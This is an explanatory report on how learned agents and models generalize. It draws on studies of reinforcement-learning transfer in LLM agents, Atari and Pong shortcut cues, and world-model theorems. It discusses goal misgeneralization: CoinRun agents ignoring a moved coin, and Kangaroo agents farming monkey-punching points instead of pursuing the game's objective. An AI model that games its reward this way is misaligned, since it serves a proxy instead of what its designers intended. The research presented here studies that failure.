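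*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) examined networks that imitate a physics-based model or a reconstruction of past weather. The networks reproduced their source's temperature extremes but lost some of its memory over land in summer, meaning how long unusual conditions persist. One of the sources used different sea temperatures from the networks, but that does not explain the loss, because a conventional model with the same sea temperatures as the networks kept this memory. Training may be part of the cause, because two of the networks learned by minimizing the error of 12-hour forecasts, which does little to penalize errors in slow soil changes.

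The researchers tested those two networks on hot days in 2001–2010, a decade left out of the training data. This is a fair check against memorizing particular summers. But the training data included the warmer years after 2010 as well as earlier decades, so the test could not show how the networks would perform in a climate warmer than any they were trained on. Withholding the warmest years instead would come closer to testing that.

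## Game-playing agents tested with one thing changed

Researchers can change one detail of a video game and have a trained program play it again, whereas they can't warm the real oceans by 4 °C to test a climate model. If the program fails even though the change made the game no harder, its skill depended on that detail.

Most of these programs, known as agents, learn by reinforcement learning, the method that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used to set catches in simulated fisheries. Training adjusts an agent's parameters to raise its future reward, and a simple version does this by making rewarded actions more likely:

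new parameter = old parameter + step size × reward × slope

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with the parameter. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, and moves right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it moves right half the time. If it moves right and earns a reward of 1, the slope is 0.5, so a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of moving right to 62%. If it moves left and earns nothing, θ stays the same. Neither calculation uses any information about why moving right earns a reward.

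### Language models in unfamiliar environments

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for tasks such as shopping on a website. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how far the resulting skills carry over. They used five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a household, and a grid world with simple objects. They trained a separate copy of a language model in each one and then tested every copy in all five. These are the scores out of 100 for the larger of their two models:

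| Training environment | Shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 67 |
| Shop | 87 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 79 |
| Search | 47 | 46 | 35 | 17 | 80 |
| Crafting | 38 | 32 | 81 | 32 | 78 |
| Household | 34 | 30 | 36 | 92 | 73 |
| Grid world | 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | 89 |

Training raised the model's score by about 41 points on average in the environment where it was trained, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Skills carried over much better within one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the model only on the shop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17 to 78.

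The best transfer was from search to shopping. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the copy trained on search picked out the key details. That copy gained more points in the shopping environment than in the search environment it was trained in.

The worst case was the copy trained in the grid world, whose shopping score fell from 29 to 10. Unlike the shop, the grid world lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded from the agent's behaviour that it had come to depend on the list. This is plausible, but the environments differ in many other ways. Training another copy in the grid world without the list would test the explanation directly.

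Training in several environments helped. A copy trained in the shop and then in the crafting game did slightly better at crafting than one trained only on crafting, and it lost almost none of its shopping skill. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, but left none of the five as an unfamiliar test.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so the averages may not hold for larger or newer ones. Other kinds of training may also transfer better. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that models generalized better after training on general material in a computer environment, which they had to explore to find the information they needed.

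### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment isolated a single cue. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. The agent earns a reward only for getting the coin.

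In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either one.

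A level has a wall at its end as well as a coin, so when the coin was moved, an agent that had learned to head for the wall would have behaved the same way as one that had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to separate the two explanations, and these supported moving right.

The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because the agent may run into some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

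Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. In one, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. Its training had not established whether the colour or the shape mattered. In another maze, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

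### Watching the wrong paddle

The CoinRun researchers suspected the cue in advance and designed their test around it, but a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt found a cue in Pong that nobody had suspected. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the final score runs from −21 to 21.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can read. Their system lists the objects on the screen with their positions, then calculates relations such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. Another program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a distance is greater than 15 pixels.

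The tree for Pong showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. During random play, the researchers measured a 99.6% correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

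Standard agents learn directly from the screen image and have no such tree to read. Researchers often inspect them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a decision. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but could not show how the agent used each one. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play.

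An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could lower a standard agent's score for other reasons, so a second test kept everything visible. The group held the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. They could not edit the game's code, so they did this by changing its memory while it ran. An agent that tracked the ball should do no worse. But in the group's later tests, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

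The readable agent was simple to repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and scored about the same as before in the ordinary game. The agent had never needed the opponent's position, but no one could have known this from its high score.

### Easier games that agents lost

The same group then looked for this problem in other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested agents from six reinforcement learning methods on 17 Atari games and 32 altered versions, without retraining the agents for the altered versions. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because a worse score in a harder game would prove little.

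They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The final data covered 128 people. These are some of the average scores before and after the change, for people and for agents trained with PPO and IMPALA, another of the six methods:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
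|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent pauses | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all traffic stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

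People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, whose altered version added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half in 10 games, and the other methods did even worse.

Random play can score differently in the two versions of a game, so the researchers measured each score from the random level:

relative change = (new score above random − old score above random) / old score above random

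Random play in Pong loses by about 20.6 points in both versions. PPO therefore fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a drop of 85%, while people rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. People adapted better to the changes, but PPO still scored about as well after the drop as people had in the original game, so the study doesn't show that people were better players.

The colour change in Breakout is the clearest failure, because the paddle, ball and bricks all behaved as before. Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player is supposed to reach a captive baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earned more reward, so agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. Removing the monkeys made the level safer but also took away those points. A score of zero there may mean only that the agents had learned to do what was rewarded.

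People also had advantages that the agents lacked. They read a description of each game's objective, and they read on Freeway's instruction page that the cars would be stopped. They could also keep learning while playing the altered version. Because they always played it last, some of their improvement may have come from practice. Giving half of them the altered version first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the change.

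An agent that did well on one altered version of a game could do badly on a similar one. IMPALA did well in Freeway when all the cars stopped, but its score fell from 33 to 11 in a version that stopped the cars at the edge. PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 in that version.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received lists or outlines of objects instead of the full image. These agents handled colour changes well, but most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in performance.

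### Reward compared with imitation

Despite these failures, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training by reward can produce more than narrow habits. The study compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The researchers gave some SFT to an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that handles text and images. They then trained one copy by reward and another with more SFT, using the same amount of computing for each.

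One task was a card game in which the model must make 24 from four cards, using each once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a king, 9, 3 and 2, the model could answer 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 under the old rule, but needed something like (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 under the new one. The instructions always stated the current rule, so the model did not have to guess the new values.

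The other task was finding a route through real streets. The model gave compass directions such as "north" in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Chu and colleagues also ran separate tests with a different card colour and with cities other than New York, where the training routes were:

| Change in the test | At the start | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
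| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Left and right, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Left and right, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black, as images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities, streets as images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for left and right are the share of individual steps that were correct, and the others are the share of whole tasks completed. Reward training improved the result in every case, while imitation worsened it. The model probably kept giving compass directions regardless of the instructions, which would explain the drop from 80.8% to 1.3%.

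The gains on the new card values were small, however. During reward training, a checking program commented on each answer, and the model could try again. Performance under the new card values rose by about 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. Practice at correcting answers therefore seems to account for much of the transfer, at least in the card game.

Later researchers accept that reward training often transfers better than imitation, but dispute how much of the gap comes from imitation itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model's answers can match or beat reward training in some cases, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap. Imitation can also transfer when the model has new material to read. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model agents,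 ToolLLM was trained on examples of tool use and did well with software tools absent from its training. The survey explains that using an unfamiliar tool requires a model to understand the tool's documentation rather than repeat memorized commands.

Xi and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Chu and colleagues, because a new card value is a much smaller change than a move from a grid world to a shop. Xi and colleagues did not train an imitation model, so their modest gains do not show that imitation would have done better.

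### What decides whether the skill carries over

A misleading cue is most dangerous when an agent can rely on it in training without losing reward. In CoinRun, an agent that always ran right lost none. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits about 55% of the randomly placed ones, it misses fewer than 1% of all coins in such training. Over enough levels, that small loss taught the agents the difference between going for the coin and running right.

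The correlation does not have to be perfect for an agent to rely on a cue. In Pong it was slightly less than perfect, but a paddle can be a little off-centre and still return the ball. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to favour cues that are easier to learn than the real objective or that bring rewards more often.

Variety in training helps if it includes the feature that later changes. CoinRun's levels had many different layouts, and the agents coped well with new ones, but the coin had always been in the same place. Similarly, Thompson's circuit tolerated the temperatures that had occurred during its search but not those well outside that range. The variation need not cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, by contrast,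 the cheese was placed near the top right corner in training, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large area.

The order of training environments can matter as well as their variety. In Xi and colleagues' tests, a model trained in the grid world and then on search scored almost 16 points higher at crafting than one trained on the same two environments in the opposite order. They think this is because the grid world gives detailed feedback and search gives little, so the first order goes from easy to hard.

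What a model can do before training also affects the result. An Atari agent that learns from the screen starts with no basis for treating a red ball as still a ball. The language model in the street task already used "left" and "right" correctly in 81% of steps before the two copies diverged. Reward training built on that ability, but further imitation training nearly destroyed it.

Reward training also needs a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial imitation training, the model gave such long and rambling answers to the card problems that the checker could not extract a result to reward, and the model never improved. When they started from a model with too much imitation training, it kept applying the old rule, and reward training could not restore its performance under the new one.

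## Whether success under feedback requires a model of the world

The Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle won easily without tracking the ball. Results like this seem to support Edmonds and Gershenson's claim that an adaptive model may not represent anything in the world. But since 1970 several researchers have tried to prove that anything successful enough must contain a model of what it deals with. Whether they have done so depends on how much success they require and what they count as a model.

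### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that regulating a system requires a model of it is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The paper comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby argued that, if the claim holds, a brain that keeps its owner alive must work by forming models of its surroundings. More than 1,700 later works have cited the paper, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, though people still debate whether the proof supports the title.

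In their set-up, a system can be in various states, and a regulator responds to each state with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by its entropy:

entropy = − sum over outcomes of p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always give the same response to the same state.

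Suppose a disturbance puts the system in state 0, 1 or 2, each equally often. The regulator detects the state and picks action 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is the sum of the two numbers, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more. To keep the outcome at 0, the regulator must pick action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1, and action 1 in state 2. The outcome then has an entropy of zero. If the regulator always picks the same action, all three outcomes occur equally often, and the entropy is about 1.58 bits.

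The proof starts with a regulator that responds inconsistently to the same state. Suppose it responds to state 1 with action 2 nine times out of ten, and with action 1 otherwise. The outcome is then 0 in 29 cases out of 30 and 2 in the remaining one. Changing those action 1 responses to action 2 makes the more common outcome even more common, which always lowers the entropy, in this case from 0.21 bits to zero. So if a regulator has reached the lowest possible entropy, each state can lead to only one outcome.

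Such a regulator may still alternate between actions that produce the same outcome. Conant and Ashby considered this unnecessary complexity, so they kept one action for each state and dropped the others, which leaves the entropy unchanged. They called the resulting rule, which assigns one action to each state, a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby also assumed that all the best regulators produce the same pattern of outcomes. That assumption fails in the example, because a regulator could keep the outcome at 1 or 2 just as steadily as at 0. They thought that allowing for this would only complicate the proof. But the example also shows that low entropy doesn't mean that anyone wants the outcome. By this measure, a house that stays at 10 °C all winter is as well regulated as one that stays at 20 °C.

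### A regulator that ignores the system

Now let the outcome be the product of the two numbers instead of the sum, again minus 3 if it is 3 or more. These are the outcomes under both rules:

| State | Sum, with actions 0, 1, 2 | Product, with actions 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |

Under the product rule, action 0 always gives outcome 0, so a switch jammed at 0 would be a perfect regulator. It would also count as a model, because "always 0" assigns one action to each state.

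Even under the sum rule, the regulator's three responses don't show how often each state occurs or what another action would have led to. They resemble the heating table, which listed one setting for each outdoor temperature. Conant and Ashby therefore used "model" for the kind of thing that Edmonds and Gershenson thought might represent nothing, and the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He also noticed that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that merely copied the state would count as a model of it, however complicated the system was.

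### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator only some data about the system and changed the criterion for success from low entropy to the highest expected payoff. The best action then depends only on how probable each state is, given the data. But a regulator could still map data to actions without calculating those probabilities.

To rule this out, he had the information arrive in two stages. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary. Later it receives information about which problem it has to solve, and it must act using only the summary and this new information.

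Suppose a regulator reads a barometer in the morning, and the reading implies a 30%, 60% or 80% chance of rain. In the afternoon, someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not. But at 70 cents the ticket is worth buying at 80% and not at 60%, and that summary doesn't distinguish the two. If the price could be anything, the regulator has to remember the chance of rain. It doesn't need to remember the reading, because two readings that both imply 60% call for the same decision at any given price.

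Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. It requires that the regulator makes optimal decisions, has to store information between the two stages, and stores as little as possible. The later problems must also be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's states require different actions in at least one problem. The stored information must then match those probabilities exactly, though it can encode them in any form. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* builds on one of his intermediate versions and allows for partly random outcomes.

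This is a much better reason to expect a model, and it also suggests when not to expect one. The Pong agent only ever played one opponent at one game, so it didn't have to keep information about the ball. But the conditions are strict. Real agents are rarely optimal, and one with spare memory could just store the barometer reading.

Conant and Ashby thought that reacting to errors was an inferior way to regulate, because an error has to happen first. In their example, a cow senses cold air at its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled. In 1976 the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham studied feedback controllers, which do react to errors, and asked what it takes to remove an error completely.

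Under the internal model principle, a controller can fully correct for a disturbance only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The proof covers linear systems and requires the controller to keep working if the system changes slightly. Take a cruise control that adds one unit of throttle per second for every km/h the car is too slow. On a steady slope, it adds throttle until the car is back at the right speed. If the hill keeps getting steeper, so that the car needs three more units of throttle every second, the car settles at 3 km/h too slow. To remove that error, the controller must also track how fast the need for throttle is growing. The controller then contains a model of how the hill changes, but it still has no figure for the car's weight.

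### Surviving changes in what causes what

The newer theorems assume more than success in one situation. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent does well after many different shifts in its environment, its decisions reveal an approximate causal model of that environment. They described this as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

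Their proof changes the environment step by step and watches for the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose an inspector has to guess each morning whether a machine will fail that day. It fails on 20% of days, so the best guess is that it will not. Researchers then sabotage the machine on a random share of days, and tell the inspector the share but not the days. The best guess changes when the total chance of failure reaches 50%, which happens at

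share of days sabotaged = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the chance of failure without sabotage. A perfect inspector switches at 37.5%, and anyone who sees the switch can work backwards to a p of 20%.

The same method can distinguish a cause from a symptom. The machine is often hot on the days it fails, but the heat could be either. The researchers heat it every day and repeat the test:

| Situation | Chance of failure without sabotage | Share sabotaged when the guess changes |
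|---|---|---|
| Machine left alone | 20% | 37.5% |
| Machine heated, and heat causes failures | 35% | 23% |
| Machine heated, but heat is only a symptom | 20% | 37.5% |

An inspector who guesses well in all of these tests must have the right answer about heat, even if nobody can find it by looking inside the inspector.

Richens and Everitt also covered imperfect agents. They measured each agent's regret, the difference between its average result and the best possible one, and found that when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. If the inspector can be right up to 10 percentage points less often than a perfect one, the switch could come anywhere from 31% to 44%, which gives a p anywhere from 11% to 27%. If heat raised the chance of failure only from 20% to 22%, the test could miss the increase.

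The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent makes a single decision that does not affect the environment, and it knows what has changed. It must do well after changes to every variable that matters, including ones it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of those changes. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average. Game-playing agents that fail when one feature changes don't come close to meeting these conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply that they have a causal model.

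It is more useful as a limit on what training can achieve. If the training data cannot show whether heat causes failures, no method can reliably produce an inspector who copes with every change unless it gets that information, or a suitable assumption, from elsewhere. Richens and Everitt gave the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know what the treatment does. The pneumonia models whose predictions reflected the effects of intensive care did not contain this knowledge in any usable form.

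### Reading a model from an agent's choices

A second theorem varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can achieve enough goals that take many steps, its choices reveal the probability of each result of each action. The paper was partly a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit representations because the world is its own best model.

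They assumed a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal of up to n steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short of that agent.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be met. Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a part works 30% of the time. Before making ten attempts, the robot must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to at most k successes, and the right button to more than k. When k is 2, the right button is better because its goal has a 62% chance of being met. When k is 3, the left button is better, at 65%. A robot that always chooses the better button therefore switches from right to left at 3, which is the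 median number of successes.

Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the number at which the robot switches and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 25%. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 29.5%. All the information comes from which button the robot presses, so nobody has to watch it grip anything.

For a result with probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

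√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 100 attempts count as a goal of 201 steps, since the robot has to return to the part each time. The formula guarantees an error of at most 4.6 percentage points for a perfect robot, and 6.5 points for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. Longer goals reduce the error for any failure rate below 100%. But the agent can be ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, goals of 201 steps guarantee only that the estimate of its probability is within about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the probability itself.

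An agent whose goal concerns only the next step doesn't need a model. It only has to identify the action most likely to produce the goal state. If one button turns on a light 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a complete list of such choices places no limit on any of the probabilities, because the same choices would be optimal in a world where every action had identical effects, whatever those effects were.

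They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals. However, this agent had been built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there but leaves open whether an agent trained by reward alone would acquire one.

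The theorem also does not show how an agent works inside. Richens and colleagues said explicitly that they had proved that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right first move for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem.

Reaching many goals also requires less knowledge than continuing to work after many shifts. A controller that could reach any indoor temperature would have to encode how many degrees each kilowatt adds, but not whether a weak heater or leaky walls kept that number low. It would have to encode the cause too in order to set the right temperature on the first night after a repair.

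### Extensions and objections from 2026

Several 2026 papers relaxed or questioned these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that simpler goals are enough. In the robot example, one could have the robot choose between aiming for a single success and aiming for several failures in a row. If the chance of success is 30%, three failures in a row are more likely than one success, but four are less likely, so the robot would choose three failures over a success but not four. Those two choices alone show that the chance is between 27.6% and 31.8%. With such goals, the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly in proportion to log n / n instead of 1 / √n.

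Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment. The result for hidden states is odd, because an agent to which every state looks the same can still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by moving at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually make all the required attempts. How many of them succeed is a matter of chance, so the agent only needs to work out which button to press at the start. It can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes acknowledged that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Such goals seem more natural for an agent that learns from feedback, since it can only get feedback on what it or someone else observes.

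Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst case with an average, so the agent may do badly on some goals as long as its average regret is low. This is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker, because the upper bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are. Nayebi also proved that an agent with incomplete observations must have a memory that distinguishes pasts with clearly different futures, provided its tasks test the difference. He pointed out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

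Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some causal questions unanswered. It might include the share of patients who recover with a drug and the share who recover without it, but those figures would not show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway.

A more direct objection is that imperfect agents cannot meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem for very long goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose their actions using only the current state and goal. For any such agent that is not optimal, and any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. Small shortfalls can accumulate. For example, an agent that does each step 99% as well as possible would do a chain of 500 steps less than 1% as well as possible.

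The objection weakens the claim that an agent that often fails must still have an excellent model if its goals are long enough. It is less of a problem for the method of recovering the model, because Richens and colleagues allowed agents with memory, their proof uses only a small set of goals, and their test agent violated the conditions anyway.

Lu and colleagues proposed checking one transition at a time. An agent shopping on a website may need to predict accurately what happens when it logs in, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never visits. For a result with a probability of 30%, goals built from 100 repetitions and a failure rate of 5%, their formula limits the error to about 1.7 percentage points. Because their procedure needs the true probability as an input, it can certify what an agent knows about a familiar system but cannot be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

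Most of the adaptive models in this report had only one goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated exactly how much information an optimal decision rule for a single reward gives about its environment. If there are n states and m actions, there are mⁿ rules that assign one action to each state. Before anything is known about the environment, each rule is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives n × log₂ m bits of information.

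For an environment with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. The rule carries some information about the environment, but far too little to reconstruct it or to work out the best rule for most other goals.

### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

These theorems concern what someone could work out from an agent's behaviour. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained network applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately, including in systems it was not trained on.

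Newton's law of gravitation would explain these orbits:

force = G × mass of the sun × mass of the planet / distance²

Newton's law of gravitation also applies to quantities the network was not trained to predict, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. Vafa and colleagues used a small number of examples to adapt the network to predict this force, then used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. The formula was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

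They called their general test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. They adapted a network to many small artificial data sets, each consistent with a proposed model of the world, and examined how the network extended them. A network that has learned mechanics should treat two planets alike when their masses, positions and velocities are alike, even if their earlier orbits differed. The orbit network did not do this consistently. It seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting positions but did not carry over to other quantities.

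This is consistent with the theorem about general agents, because the two papers define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues count anything that gives roughly the right probabilities for the next state, and by that definition the orbit network is a good world model. Vafa and colleagues wanted the model to be organized around the quantities in Newton's law. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, so saying that a system has a world model is not very informative unless the kind is specified.

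The failure also depended on the training. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu and colleagues had a similar network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs, which made its predictions more stable. With a long record of past positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had. When limited to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to forces.

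The likely reason is that a long record shows the shape of the orbit, and continuing an ellipse doesn't require knowing what causes it. The last few positions give only where the planet is and how fast it is moving, so to predict the next one, the network also needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. The Darmstadt group made a similar change when it removed the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent's input. In both cases, the researchers already knew the right explanation and removed information that had made it unnecessary, which is harder to do for a system nobody understands.

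### Representation as a matter of use

All of this work looks for a model in the agent or its behaviour. But many philosophers of science think that structure alone cannot make something a representation. On their view, often called pragmatic, a model represents something because someone uses it to do so. Ronald Giere included the user in his definition, in which a scientist uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen gave the example of a salt shaker, which can represent Madagascar if the people at the dinner table agree that it does.

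Conant and Ashby had run into the same problem. They went from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to maps with exaggerated heights to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that one could make almost any claim about models true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They chose a definition anyway, and most later objections have been to it.

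*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the switch jammed at 0. The theorem therefore holds even for simple robots that seem to manage without any model, but the model is then partly the observer's contribution.

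The pragmatic view fits Edmonds and Gershenson's distinction well, because they also classified models by how people use them. On this view, their statement that an adaptive model may not represent anything means that it can work without anyone treating its parts as claims about the world. People can still start treating them that way later. If researchers use the method of Richens and colleagues to infer probabilities from an agent's choices, then compare those probabilities with measurements, they are using the choices as a representational model, though the agent has not changed.

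However, using a model to represent something does not make the model accurate. The people at the table can decide that the salt shaker is Madagascar, but they can't learn the shape of the coast from it. Similarly, a homeowner can use the tuned figure of 0.25 to represent the walls' heat loss, but that doesn't make 0.25 the actual heat loss.
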